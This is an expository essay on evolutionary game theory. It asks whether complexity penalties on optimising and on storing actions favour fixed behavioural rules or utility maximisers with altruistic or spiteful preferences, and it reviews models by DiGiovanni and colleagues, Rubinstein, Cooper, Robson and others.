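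Altruists cannot return one at a time, because a lone altruist earns 0.441 − ε_R among agents that always play 0.667. But if altruists made up more than about 35 per cent of the population, they would meet each other often enough to do better than the fixed rule, provided ε_R is small. Evolutionary stability does not rule this out, because it guarantees protection only against rare mutants.

### Machines with fewer parts

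Economists had already found a similar process in repeated games. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting is best whatever the other player does. If the game repeats without end, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) asked what happens to these threats if players also prefer simpler strategies.

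Rubinstein represented each strategy as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. A machine that always defects needs one state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two. A machine that cooperates until the other player defects and then punishes for three rounds needs at least four. He assumed that every state a player keeps slightly lowers that player's payoff, even if the state is never used.

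Two players who use tit-for-tat always cooperate with each other, so neither ever uses the state that defects. Each can reduce its complexity penalty by dropping that state, but the machine that remains cooperates unconditionally, so a defector can exploit it. The fixed 0.75 rule undermines the altruists in the same way, by dropping an ability to respond that seems useless among altruists but protects against exploitation. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the way organisations and human abilities degenerate when they aren't used regularly. In his model, players who can change machines at any stage of the game never settle on full cooperation. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) found that equilibrium machines must still meet strict conditions when players trade payoffs against states in more general ways.

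Rubinstein penalises operating a rule and explicitly leaves out the difficulty of computing the best one, whereas DiGiovanni and colleagues' ε_R is a penalty for computing best responses. Their result is closer to one that Banks and Sundaram published in 1990. As DiGiovanni and colleagues describe it, Banks and Sundaram also penalised the number of different states that each state can lead to, and only equilibria of the one-shot game remained stable. A machine that ignores its partner needs only one transition from each state, so this penalty falls on responsiveness. Abreu and Sethi made the same distinction as DiGiovanni and colleagues in a 2003 model of bargaining, where any penalty on rationality, however small, made fixed behaviour evolutionarily stable.

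In *In and out of equilibrium II*, van Veelen and García (2012) proved that when each state carries a complexity penalty, a neutrally stable strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma must begin by defecting. One such machine defects in the first round, cooperates for as long as its partner does, and returns to its starting state if its partner defects. Because it starts every game in its punishing state, it gains nothing by dropping that state. Cooperation can therefore survive a complexity penalty if the states that punish defection are also used regularly.

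### Costs that break ties and costs that add up

Rubinstein's penalty is *lexicographic*: players compare payoffs first and count states only if the payoffs are equal. Any gain in payoff, however small, justifies a machine of any size. A *finite* penalty subtracts a definite amount from fitness, so a small gain in payoff may not justify a large machine. Rubinstein chose lexicographic penalties mainly for simplicity, as an approximation to penalties that are small compared with the payoffs. The penalty ε_R is finite, but its size doesn't matter in Proposition 2, which uses it only to break ties.

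Cooper (1996) studied finite costs in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, he argues that lexicographic costs suit the start-up cost of developing a capacity, while finite costs suit the cost of each use. They count developing an optimisation procedure as a start-up cost. They count learning a separate response for each context, and recognising when it applies, as costs of use. On this view ε_R should be tiny, but the penalty for storing many responses, which matters only across several games, may be substantial.

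This division is not entirely convincing. DiGiovanni and colleagues justify ε_R by the extra computation a utility maximiser does within a game, which it must repeat for every new partner. Cooper's own argument implies that this part of the penalty should be finite. Proposition 2 holds whether or not it is finite, but this affects how an agent compares optimising with memorising.

A tiny cost also seems unlikely to determine what happens in a real population. Van Veelen and García proved that if every state has a positive cost, always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy with a *uniform invasion barrier*, a minimum share of the population that any mutant must exceed before it can spread. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, likewise found that no other single strategy reliably draws a slightly disturbed population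 back to itself. These results hold however small the cost is. Yet in van Veelen and García's simulations, cooperation rose gradually as the cost fell, towards its level with no cost. In these simulations, where the payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a cost of 0.1 per state was enough to bring cooperation close to zero when the game never ended.

In a finite population, chance can outweigh a very small difference in fitness. A mutant about as fit as the residents may spread by luck and make the population vulnerable to a second mutant that could not have invaded before. Van Veelen and García call this an *indirect invasion*. In one example, unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat, and defectors then replace the cooperators.

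If optimising carries no penalty, the externality game allows indirect invasions in both directions. Copies that always play 0.75 can drift into a population of altruists, after which rules with lower effort take over. Egoists who optimise can also drift into a population that always plays 0.667, after which altruists can invade the egoists. A positive ε_R helps the copies and hinders the egoists, so it favours fixed rules. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the penalty and of the population. Van Veelen and García found that with the penalty held constant, a larger population made it harder to leave universal defection, because small differences in fitness then matter more relative to chance.

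A tiny complexity penalty has its full effect if agents always choose an exact best response. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) models players who repeatedly observe a sample of the population and switch to the machine that does best against that sample, using complexity only to break ties. If machine size is limited, everyone ends up with the one-state machine that always defects. Proposition 2 is therefore a better guide to selection that responds to very small differences than to selection in which luck plays a large part.

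### The secret handshake

The stable outcome in Proposition 2 can be wasteful. With κ = 0.5, everyone would be fitter if all played 1 instead of 0.667. An older argument suggests that populations should not remain stuck at such an outcome.

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some better for everyone than others. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. A population that always plays B is evolutionarily stable against mutants that always play A, because a lone mutant gets 0. Robson introduced a mutant that carries a signal, known as the *secret handshake*, without lowering its payoff. It plays A with partners that carry the signal and B with everyone else, so it gets 1 against residents, as they do against each other, and 2 against other mutants.

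In 2007 Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya generalised the argument to the evolution of preferences. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, they showed that if players have a finite number of actions, can see each other's preferences and may have any utility function, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Their mutant is indifferent between all outcomes, so every action is a best response for it. It can therefore play whatever the residents play when it meets them and an efficient action when it meets its own kind. It needs no separate signal because its preferences are visible.

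The same kind of mutant can also destabilise populations in the externality game, which has infinitely many actions. Against agents that always play 0.667, it plays 0.667 and gets 0.444. Against altruists with α = 1/3, it plays 0.75 and gets 0.469. Against another mutant, it plays 1 and gets 0.5. If the mutant pays no complexity cost, neither the fixed-action population nor the altruist population is stable.

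DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the mutant is too complex to invade. It has to choose different equilibria with different partners, and they give it a complexity penalty ε_H for this, which they assume is larger than ε_R. A lone mutant among agents that always play 0.667 then earns 0.444 − ε_H, while those agents earn 0.444. The mutant no longer ties with them, so the fixed rule is still evolutionarily stable.

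This proof works for any positive ε_H, whether or not it is higher than ε_R, because the fixed rule incurs neither penalty. It seems safe to assume that ε_H is positive, since the mutant needs everything the fixed rule needs and also has to recognise its own kind.

When the residents are utility maximisers, it matters which complexity penalty is larger. Altruists earn 0.469 − ε_R among themselves, and a lone mutant earns 0.469 − ε_H among them, so they can keep it out only if ε_H is larger. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a reason for assuming that it is, but do not derive this from a model of computation. A mutant that can match any population in any game may well need more machinery than an altruist. In a single game, though, it could store just two actions, 0.75 for strangers and 1 for its own kind, and never compute a best response. If recognising its own kind is easy, this could take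 less machinery than optimising. The objection doesn't affect Proposition 2, because fixed rules replace the altruists anyway.

A positive cost also does not keep out mutants that arrive together in large enough numbers. In a population that always plays 0.667, a mutant earns an extra 0.056 when it meets another mutant, so mutants gain once their share of the population exceeds ε_H/0.056. That threshold is 1.8 per cent if ε_H is 0.001. If ε_H is 0.00002, two mutants in a population of a thousand are enough. Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, studied mutants that could send a costly signal before each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that cooperation still occurred for a positive fraction of the time even as mutations became extremely rare. So even when a cost makes a population evolutionarily stable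 against the handshake, the handshake can still affect behaviour in the long run.

A dispute about finite automata also centres on whether a mutant's gains from meeting its own kind should count before its complexity. In repeated games, a machine can use its opening moves as a handshake to recognise its own kind. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, used a modified definition of stability that compares all payoffs first, including those mutants get from each other, and counts states only if the payoffs tie. Extra states then do not stop a handshaking mutant, and Binmore and Samuelson found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this means the machines cooperate after an initial phase.

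Cooper replaced their lexicographic costs with small finite ones and found that almost any average payoff between mutual defection and full cooperation could be neutrally stable. He attributed the difference to the kind of cost, but Volij argues that it comes from the definition of stability. Under the standard definition, a mutant that has more states and earns no more against the residents cannot invade, whatever it would earn against its own kind. Always defecting is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy, with either kind of cost. If only neutral stability is required, Cooper's wide range of outcomes returns, also with either kind of cost. Volij also points out that the modified definition can classify a machine as stable even when a player could get the same payoff against it with fewer states, which means the machine isn't a Nash equilibrium once complexity counts.

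Van Veelen and García offer a way to reconcile the two definitions. Counting the mutants' payoffs from each other before complexity, as Binmore and Samuelson do, fits small populations with low complexity costs. Counting complexity first fits large populations with high costs. This follows from the threshold of ε_H/0.056, which is the share of the population that mutants need. A lower cost reduces that share, and a single mutant makes up a larger share of a small population.

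DiGiovanni and colleagues only conjecture that a large enough ε_H would keep the handshake out when agents play several different games. The outcome could then depend on how ε_H compares with ε_R, because the residents may be utility maximisers that incur a complexity penalty of their own.

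## Why a utility function can win across many games

In a single game, a fixed rule stores only one action. But most animals compete for food, look for shelter and deal with partners and rivals, and an action that works in one of these situations often fails in another. An animal with a separate response for each has more to remember as the situations multiply, while a utility function applies to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues use this to explain how altruism and spite could persist even though a fixed rule wins any single game. They credit the idea to Piccinini and Schulz, who argued for it in 2018 without a formal model. Piccinini and Schulz claimed that agents with situation-specific habits avoid the fixed overhead of optimising but do worse in some variable environments than agents with one compact procedure.

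### What each strategy pays

Suppose that each generation plays K different games. A fixed rule now lists an action for each game and pays a per-parameter penalty, ε_P, for every distinct action on the list. A utility maximiser applies the same preference weight α in every game, so it pays ε_P once, plus the cost of optimising, ε_R:

- fixed rule: ε_P × (number of distinct actions)
- utility maximiser: ε_R + ε_P

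For example, a rule that plays 0.667 in one game and 0.4 in another incurs a penalty of 2ε_P, while a rule that plays 0.5 in both incurs only ε_P. Using a single action for everything therefore minimises the penalty, though it may fit every game badly. A full list of actions can fit each game exactly, but its penalty exceeds that of a utility function once the extra actions add more than ε_R.

This cost function is an assumption. DiGiovanni and colleagues say that an ideal one would come from an accurate model of how much energy different kinds of thinking use, which they do not attempt to build. They prove a theorem for a single game but rely on simulations for several games.

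### Ten players and two games

Every simulation uses two versions of the externality game, which differ only in κ, the effect of one player's effort on the other's productivity. Fitness is the average payoff from the two games, weighted by how often each comes up, minus the complexity penalty. The penalty for optimising is always 0.00001.

The population has ten players. Each starts, with equal probability, as a fixed rule with random actions or a utility maximiser with a random weight. In each of 30 rounds, every player picks a random member of the population and switches to the best response to that member, taking the penalties into account. A player may instead switch to a random strategy, but the probability of this starts at 1 per cent and soon falls to zero. A run contains about 0.36 random switches on average, and most runs contain none, so the simulations mainly show where repeated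 best responses lead. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that this process is more like agents learning during their lives than like genetic inheritance. Even tiny penalties have their full effect, because players always choose an exact best response.

In each experiment they set ε_P to roughly the smallest value at which almost all populations became utility maximisers. The simulations therefore show which utility evolves when the penalty for storing actions is high enough, but not whether utility maximisers win at realistic penalties.

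The first experiment pairs a game in which effort has almost no effect on the other player (κ = 0.001) with one whose κ ranges from −0.9 to 0.9. Each makes up half of all encounters, and ε_P is 0.001. Altruism evolves when the second game's κ is clearly positive, and spite evolves when it is clearly negative. Both become stronger as κ moves away from zero. The weight stays near zero when κ is between −0.1 and 0.1, where any other weight would bring little gain. Even if the second game were the only one, the stable weight at κ = 0.1 would be 0.05, and the best commitment against egoists would raise fitness by less than 0.000002.

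At κ = −0.01, fixed rules win instead, and they use one action for both games. The equilibrium actions are 0.4975 and 0.5003, so a rule that plays about 0.499 in both is close to equilibrium in each. In the externality game, a player loses the square of the distance between its action and its best response, which here is about 0.000002, a fifth of the penalty for optimising. Raising ε_P doesn't help the utility maximisers in this case, because both strategies store one number.

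A second experiment varies how often each game comes up, with ε_P at 0.002. When κ is 0.5 in one game and −0.5 in the other, the weight falls as the harmful game becomes more common, but it is still positive when the two are equally common. When κ is −0.75 and 0.05, the population becomes spiteful even if the harmful game is rare, and the weight hardly changes further once that game makes up about a tenth of encounters. When κ is −0.05 and 0.75, the population becomes altruistic in the same way. A third experiment varies one game's κ and frequency while keeping the other game's κ at 0.001. It confirms that a minority of games with strong effects is enough to produce strong altruism or spite.

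This happens because a game's influence on the weight grows roughly with the square of κ. When κ is larger, the weight has a larger effect on a player's own effort, and the partner's response has a larger effect on the player's fitness. A game with κ = −0.75 therefore has about 200 times the influence of one with κ = 0.05, before allowing for differences in effort. Those differences explain the lean towards altruism when κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5 are equally common. Players work harder when effort helps, so more is at stake in the game with κ = 0.5.

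Fixed rules win again when one of the two games almost never comes up. Suppose everyone always plays 0.667, the equilibrium action for κ = 0.5, and the game with κ = −0.5 makes up 0.005 per cent of encounters. An egoist that works out a best response gains 0.111 in the rare game, but this raises its average fitness by only 0.0000056, about half the fitness penalty for optimising.

### How large the per-parameter penalty must be

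DiGiovanni and colleagues found the necessary ε_P by trial and error, but we can also calculate it directly from their payoff functions. One example is an equal mix of κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5.

We first need the weight that is stable among utility maximisers. It would be 1/3 if players met only in the helpful game and −0.2 if they met only in the harmful one, but each player can have only one weight. Write s for κ(1 + α). If everyone has weight α and a mutant raises its own weight slightly, its fitness in a game changes at the rate

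2κ²(s/2 − α) / [(2 − s)³(2 + s)].

The stable weight is the one at which these rates sum to zero across the two games. If the games are equally common and have opposite κ, this simplifies to α = 2s²/(4 + s²), and for κ = ±0.5, α = 0.154.

These mild altruists are less altruistic than would suit them in the helpful game, and in the harmful game they would do better with some spite. A fixed rule can exploit both. If it plays x, an altruist responds with (1 + sx)/2, so the rule earns

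(1 + κ/2)x − (1 − κs/2)x².

The best x in each game gives the following results.

| κ | Altruists play | Altruists earn | Best fixed action | Rule earns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.4558 | 0.730 | 0.4564 | 0.0007 |
| −0.5 | 0.388 | 0.1622 | 0.438 | 0.1643 | 0.0021 |

The rule gains 0.0014 on average before penalties. Its penalty is 2ε_P, while the altruists' is ε_P + ε_R, so it can invade unless ε_P is greater than 0.0014 + ε_R, which is 0.00141. A rule with a single action cannot invade, since the best one earns 0.017 less than the altruists. The simulations raised ε_P in steps of 0.0001, and a penalty of 0.0015, the first step above the calculated threshold, was enough for utility maximisers to win at every frequency tested.

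The same calculation for other frequencies gives the table below. The last column compares the fitness of the stable population with that of a population of egoists, leaving out penalties.

| Share of games with κ = −0.5 | Stable α | ε_P must exceed | Fitness compared with egoists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.0005 | +5.0% |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.0011 | +3.8% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.0014 | +2.2% |
| 70% | 0.03 | 0.0012 | +0.3% |
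| 90% | −0.13 | 0.0004 | −1.6% |

The threshold is highest when both games are common, because one weight must then serve two conflicting purposes. This agrees with the fourth experiment, in which DiGiovanni and colleagues varied ε_P and measured the population's total payoff. A small penalty was enough when nine games in ten were of the same kind. With a high penalty, the total payoff was highest when up to 70 per cent of the games were harmful, and close to its lowest at 90 per cent, where spite evolves. (The two shares are swapped in the caption of their figure, but only the version in their text fits these numbers.) At 70 per cent their simulated weight was 0.0004 instead of 0.03, a difference that barely affects fitness.

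At intermediate penalties, the population kept switching between egoists and fixed rules. Against fixed actions, no strategy earns more than an egoist, and an egoist's complexity penalty is ε_P − ε_R lower than that of a rule that stores two actions. Egoists therefore replace the rules once ε_P exceeds ε_R. But egoists respond to their partners, so a rule that plays 0.714 in the helpful game and 0.429 in the harmful one gains about 0.0013 against them, while the best single weight gains only 0.0003. While ε_P is below about 0.001, the rule is the better response, and the cycle starts again. If storing actions carries no penalty, the population settles on the base-game equilibrium actions, 0.667 and 0.4.

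### More than two games

If variety in games favours a utility function, adding games should lower the threshold. Whether it does depends on how payoffs from different games combine.

In the simulations they are averaged, which fits an animal that has a fixed number of encounters in its life, however many kinds there are. Suppose that each of K games needs its own action and that a full list would raise the average payoff by g. Utility maximisers keep the list out if

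(K − 1)ε_P > g + ε_R.

Only the left side grows as games are added. If g is 0.0014, ε_P must exceed 0.0014 when there are two games, but only 0.00014 when there are eleven.

A rule can use one action for several similar games, though, so the utility has to beat the best list of actions of every length. With a large number of games whose κ is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the stable weight is about 0.09, and a perfect list would gain about 0.00025. A list of three or four actions is too crude to gain anything. The list that is hardest to keep out has about eight actions, and ε_P has to exceed roughly 0.000025 to exclude it. Variety helps the utility a great deal, because this threshold is only two or three times ε_R, compared with 140 times in the two-game case.

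But when DiGiovanni and colleagues set out the theory, they add the payoffs up, which fits an animal for which every new game means additional encounters. The gain from a list then grows with K as well, and the condition becomes

(K − 1)ε_P > Kg + ε_R.

For the utility to win, ε_P now has to exceed g, the average gain per game, however many games there are. If similar games can share an action, adding games can make it harder for the utility to win, because each stored action is useful more often. With a hundred games spread evenly over the same range, ε_P would have to exceed about 0.0024. So variety alone does not decide whether a utility wins. It favours a utility if it brings new situations without more encounters, or if the new situations are too different to share an action.

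Alignment researchers make a similar argument about AI systems trained in varied environments. Experiments with transformers, a common type of neural network, have found thresholds in the number of training tasks.

### Is storing an action really so costly?

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the ε_P they need may look unrealistically large compared with ε_R. They respond by citing Cooper's distinction between start-up costs and costs of use.

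The ratio of more than a hundred to one is partly an artefact of choosing a very small ε_R. The threshold is the gain from the list plus ε_R, so if ε_R were a hundred times larger, ε_P would have to be 0.0024, less than two and a half times as large as ε_R. The absolute size of ε_P matters more. In the equal-shares case, remembering one more action has to lower fitness by about half a per cent. This seems a lot for remembering one number, though perhaps not for learning a new habit and how to recognise when it applies.

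The ratio could arguably be reversed, because a procedure that finds best responses in unfamiliar games also has to be stored, and it is probably much longer than a single action. If it takes up as much room as a hundred actions, ε_R is at least 100ε_P, and with averaged payoffs a utility wins only when more than a hundred games each need their own action. An animal that already plans its route to food may have much of this machinery, and ε_R would then cover only the machinery's use in social encounters.

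The cost function does not count the memory a utility maximiser may need to store payoffs. To find a best response, the maximiser has to know the payoffs of the game it is playing, which here depend on κ. If it can tell κ from the situation, the comparison with a fixed rule is fair. If it has to remember κ for each game, it stores one number per game, just as a fixed rule does, and loses its advantage.

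### One weight for every game

The result also depends on how well a single weight works across games. The externality games differ in only one number, and DiGiovanni and colleagues cite this kind of similarity to justify using a single weight. Across less similar games, the same weight can produce very different behaviour.

In Salahshour and Couzin's model, each player gives a weight δ to the other's payoff. T is the payoff of a lone defector, S that of the cooperator it exploits, R that of mutual cooperation and P that of mutual defection. A player cooperates with a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and defects against a defector if δ is below (P − S)/(T − S). In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, these limits are 0.2 and 0.4, so a player with δ = 0.3 shows tit-for-tat behaviour. If R is 3 and P is 1, the limits become 0.4 and 0.2, and the same player defects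 against cooperators and cooperates with defectors. Salahshour and Couzin call such players conditional defectors and compare them to the antisocial punishers seen in economic experiments.

Wang and Wu reach a similar conclusion in their model of partner choice. They find that players who care about both their own payoff and the joint payoff, in any fixed proportion, may fail to sustain efficient play in some games.

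A utility maximiser could do as well as the list of actions by storing a different weight for each game. But it would then incur a complexity penalty for as many numbers as the list contains, plus a penalty for optimising.

A more serious difficulty is that the cost function counts a weight of zero as a stored number. An agent that cares only about its own payoff arguably has nothing to store, since the other player's payoff doesn't enter its calculation. Suppose such an egoist saves ε_P, which is at least 0.0014 if it is high enough to keep the list of actions out. Among altruists with α = 0.154, the egoist earns only about 0.0005 less than they do, so it invades. Once egoists are established, neither altruism nor the list raises payoffs enough to offset its added complexity. The population still has an objective, but it is now the same as the payoff that selection rewards.

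Altruism does better when the games conflict less. When only a tenth of them are harmful, an egoist among altruists loses about 0.003, while the list of actions threatens the altruists only if ε_P is below 0.0005. Altruists can therefore resist both at any penalty between those two values. Complexity penalties can thus favour having an objective while still working against one that differs from the selection criterion.

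### A formula in place of a utility

DiGiovanni and colleagues let agents either list their actions or maximise a utility. An agent could also compute its action directly from the features of the game. In the externality game with m = 1, for example, it could see κ and play the equilibrium action, 1/(2 − κ). It would then have an action for every such game without having preferences or responding to its partner.

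A formula can also imitate altruists. Utility maximisers with weight α play 1/(2 − κ(1 + α)) with each other in every game, so an agent that plays 1/(2 − 1.154κ) exactly matches the altruists in the equal-shares example. Both store one number, so if working out the formula reduces fitness by less than ε_R, the agent is fitter than the altruists and spreads, whatever the size of ε_P. A reduction smaller than ε_R seems likely, because the formula takes one multiplication, one subtraction and one division, whereas a utility maximiser has to work out how it and its partner will respond to each other.

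As in a single game, formulas closer to 1/(2 − κ) take over, and once everyone uses 1/(2 − κ), neither altruists nor egoists can invade. A high per-parameter penalty therefore rules out long lists but doesn't by itself favour a utility function.

The objection is weaker if games differ in more than κ. If m varies too, the formula becomes m/(2 − κ), which is still short. But no simple formula in κ and m covers hunting, bargaining and choosing a side of the road, while a utility maximiser can handle all three if it knows the payoffs. The case for a utility function is therefore strongest when games have little in common besides having payoffs.

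Even then, an agent could compute the equilibrium of the base game and play it regardless of its partner's preferences. Such an agent has an objective and needs a general procedure for finding equilibria, but altruists and spiteful players cannot influence it. A variety of games gives an agent a reason to compute its actions from payoffs, but not a reason to respond to its partner. Altruism and spite are worthwhile in this model because partners respond to them.

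### When players treat different games as one

Economists have also studied penalties for telling games apart. In *Learning Across Games* (Mengel, 2008), players sort games into classes, choose the same way in every game in a class, and face a penalty that grows with the number of classes. They learn both the classes and the actions by repeating what has worked well.

Her example has three games with two actions each. In the first, both players want to match; in the second, both want to differ; in the third, one wants to match and the other to differ. If the first and second games each make up less than half of all encounters, players end up treating all three alike, even if the penalty for telling them apart is almost zero. On average across the games, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so both choose at random. Against a partner who chooses at random, both actions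 have the same expected payoff in every game, so knowing which game it is doesn't help. The players then get 1.5 on average in the matching game, when both could have had 2.

Mengel found that when costs are very small, players learn to distinguish two games if their equilibria have no actions in common. This is true of the externality games with κ = 0.5 and κ = −0.5, so only a substantial ε_P can make it worthwhile to stop storing a separate action for each.

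Ignoring differences between games can also work as a commitment. In *Repeated Play of Families of Games by Resource-Constrained Players* (2013), Nikandrova constructed an example in which players meet twice and face one of two games at random each time. If they can tell the games apart, they can sustain an average payoff of at most 4. If they cannot, they are less tempted to cheat in the first meeting, because a move that succeeds in one game would fail in the other, and the threat of a bad outcome in the second meeting is enough to deter them. They then average 4.25. A mutant that can tell the games apart and uses this to cheat gets only 4.1375, because its partner retaliates. The penalty for telling games apart only breaks ties here, so a crude rule can survive because it earns a higher payoff and not just because it is simpler.

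### When rules spread by imitation

The conditions above assume that selection responds to a strategy's average fitness, but people who copy each other may never see that average. *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation* (Urbano Arellano and Wang, 2023) studies agents who each apply one rule in every context. An agent compares itself with a random peer in the same context and, if the peer did better, may adopt the peer's rule in every context.

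In the simplest version, where agents always copy a peer who did better, competition between two rules works like a majority vote weighted by how often each context occurs. One rule beats another if the contexts where it does better are more common in total than the contexts where it does worse. A rule takes over from any starting mix if and only if it beats every other rule. Sometimes no rule does this. For example, if three rules rank ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst in three equally common contexts, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the population never settles.

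In Urbano Arellano and Wang's model, only the ranking of rules within each context matters, not the size of the difference. This could change which strategy wins in the externality games. With ε_P at 0.0015, the list of actions loses about 0.0015 more to the complexity penalty than the altruists do. It gains 0.0007 in the helpful game, so it does worse than the altruists there, and 0.0021 in the harmful game, so it does better. The altruists are slightly ahead on average, but in a vote the more common game would decide the winner. This is only a rough comparison, because in the model a rule's performance doesn't depend on what others do. The model also has no complexity penalty and counts a list of context-specific strategies as a single rule, so it cannot explain why a compact rule would replace a list.

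### Games that never repeat

A list of fixed behaviours doesn't help in a game that nobody has played before. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) simulates a world in which no two interactions are the same. In each one, a player chooses among options that help others but reduce its own payoff by varying amounts, and the number of options and the payoffs change every time. Strategies such as tit-for-tat can't be applied, because no option is labelled "cooperate".

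Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, adds other players' payoffs to its own, weighting each by the probability that the player has the same utility function. It can't see anyone's utility function, so it starts with a probability of one half and updates this as it watches what others do. In a population of ten that included selfish agents and unconditional altruists, it became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. It also did well when pairs met only once, if enough players could watch each other's choices. The model therefore doesn't need DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumption that preferences are visible.

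All the competitors in this changing world maximised a utility, so these runs do not compare utilities with fixed rules. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues made that comparison in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat can be used. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions they tested, and it tolerated two to three times as many mistakes as the fixed strategies could. But they attached no penalty to complexity, and their agent does far more computation than tit-for-tat. The result shows that a general strategy need not perform worse than a specialised one in the specialist's own game, but not how large a penalty on optimising would reverse this.

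General abilities may also explain how cooperation starts. Reciprocity needs some individuals who cooperate and others who reward cooperation, and neither trait is useful without the other. Geoffroy and André (2021), in *The emergence of cooperation by evolutionary generalization*, used machine learning techniques in an evolutionary model and found that reciprocity can emerge if both traits generalise beyond the contexts in which selection first favoured them. Generalising in their model produces behaviour in new contexts that selection in those contexts could not have started, whereas in the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, a general strategy saves storage in games the population already plays.

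### Which utility does well across games

Even if variety favours some utility, that utility need not include the other player's payoff. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) compared four ways of valuing outcomes over 50,000 random two-player, two-action games. Players tried to maximise their own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, or their own payoff minus the other's, or to minimise their regret, meaning how far they fell short of the best reply to what the other did. They could not see each other's preferences. Some assumed that the other player was equally likely to choose either action, while others had no estimate and chose the action whose worst outcome was least bad.

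Among players without an estimate, those who minimised regret did best, and Galeazzi and Franke proved that they were the only evolutionarily stable type. In a population of players without an estimate, regret minimisers averaged 6.63, compared with 6.46 for those who valued their own payoff, 6.28 for altruists and 5.94 for competitive players. Suppose one action yields 0 or 10, depending on the other player, and the alternative always yields 1. A player who looks only at the worst payoff takes the 1. A player who minimises its worst regret takes the risk, because it could miss out on 9 by playing safe but only 1 by taking the risk.

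When all the types competed and occasional mutations occurred, regret minimisers of both kinds made up about two thirds of the population, and most of the rest valued their own payoff and assumed even odds. Under even odds, minimising regret and maximising one's own payoff always lead to the same choice, so much of this mixture differs only in what the agents want. Altruists and competitive players nearly disappeared, because nobody could see their preferences and so caring about the other player's payoff won them no better treatment. Regret helped because it led players who could not estimate the odds to better choices.

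## Reasons for a goal of one's own that need no opponent

An altruist in the externality game gains because its partner can see what it wants and reacts. An animal looking for food alone has nobody to influence, yet it seems to want things other than offspring, such as sugar or warmth. Economists have explained this without appealing to commitment. Their explanations are of different kinds, since a reason to have an objective at all may not be a reason for that objective to differ from fitness.

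### Preset choices and utility values

Arthur Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) gives a simple counting argument for having a utility. Suppose an animal meets N foods, two at a time, and must pick the better one. If it stores a separate response for each pair, it needs N(N − 1)/2 responses. If it stores a utility for each food, it needs only N values, plus machinery for comparing them. The table assumes that each stored response or value adds 1 unit of complexity and that the machinery adds 100.

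| Foods | Cost of preset responses | Cost of a utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 105 |
| 15 | 105 | 115 |
| 16 | 120 | 116 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 150 |

The utility has the lower complexity penalty when there are sixteen or more foods, whereas with a penalty per context its advantage grows only in proportion to the number of contexts. The difference arises because the value stored for a food helps with every pair that contains it. If nuts are better than roots and roots are better than grass, nuts must be better than grass, so the animal doesn't need to store that separately. The utility ranks the foods exactly as fitness does, so this is a reason why an agent might have an objective, but not a reason for that objective to differ from fitness.

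A utility can also guide choices that no ancestor faced. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In this case, an animal chooses between two options that yield varying amounts of food, and the amount of food determines its expected number of offspring. An animal born to always take the left option does badly whenever the right one is better. Selection cannot correct this if the better option changes from one generation to the next.

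Robson's agent tries the two options in turn and keeps a running total of how far one is ahead in utility. Once the lead is large enough, the agent stays with the option that is ahead, without ever estimating a probability. Robson showed that this rule is optimal for fitness if the utility of an amount of food equals the expected number of offspring it produces.

Simply counting food would not work as well. Suppose the expected number of offspring is the square root of the amount of food. An option that always yields 4 units produces 2 offspring, while one that yields 0 or 9 units with equal probability produces only 1.5 on average. An agent that counted food would choose the second option, because it yields 4.5 units on average.

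Complexity also affects how finely a utility can distinguish between outcomes. In another of Robson's examples, an animal chooses between two meals but can tell only whether each is above or below a threshold. If both fall on the same side, it picks at random. It chooses wrongly least often, one time in four, when the threshold is the median of the meals it usually finds. With N well-placed thresholds, the error rate is 1/(2(N + 1)), so four thresholds reduce it to one in ten.

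If each threshold carries a complexity penalty, the animal will have only a few, and their best positions depend on what it usually eats. The same meal then has a high utility in a poor season and a low one in a rich season, even if its effect on fitness is the same. Robson cites Tremblay and Schultz's (1999) recordings from monkeys' brains, which are consistent with this. Many neurons responded strongly to a middling reward when the alternative was worse, but when the alternative was better, they responded strongly to the better one instead.

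### Why not simply want offspring?

An agent in the bandit problem could count its own children instead of its food, but it has too few children to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An agent that tries each once and then commits to the one that did better, choosing at random after a tie, settles on B a third of the time. It can expect 1.56 offspring from its final choice, compared with 1.67 for an agent born preferring A.

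A fixed rule to choose A would do just as well here, so the example gives a reason for inherited tastes but not for optimising. Optimising becomes useful when familiar outcomes, such as food, come from unfamiliar options. Ancestors' experience then shapes the taste for each outcome, and the individual learns which option provides that outcome.

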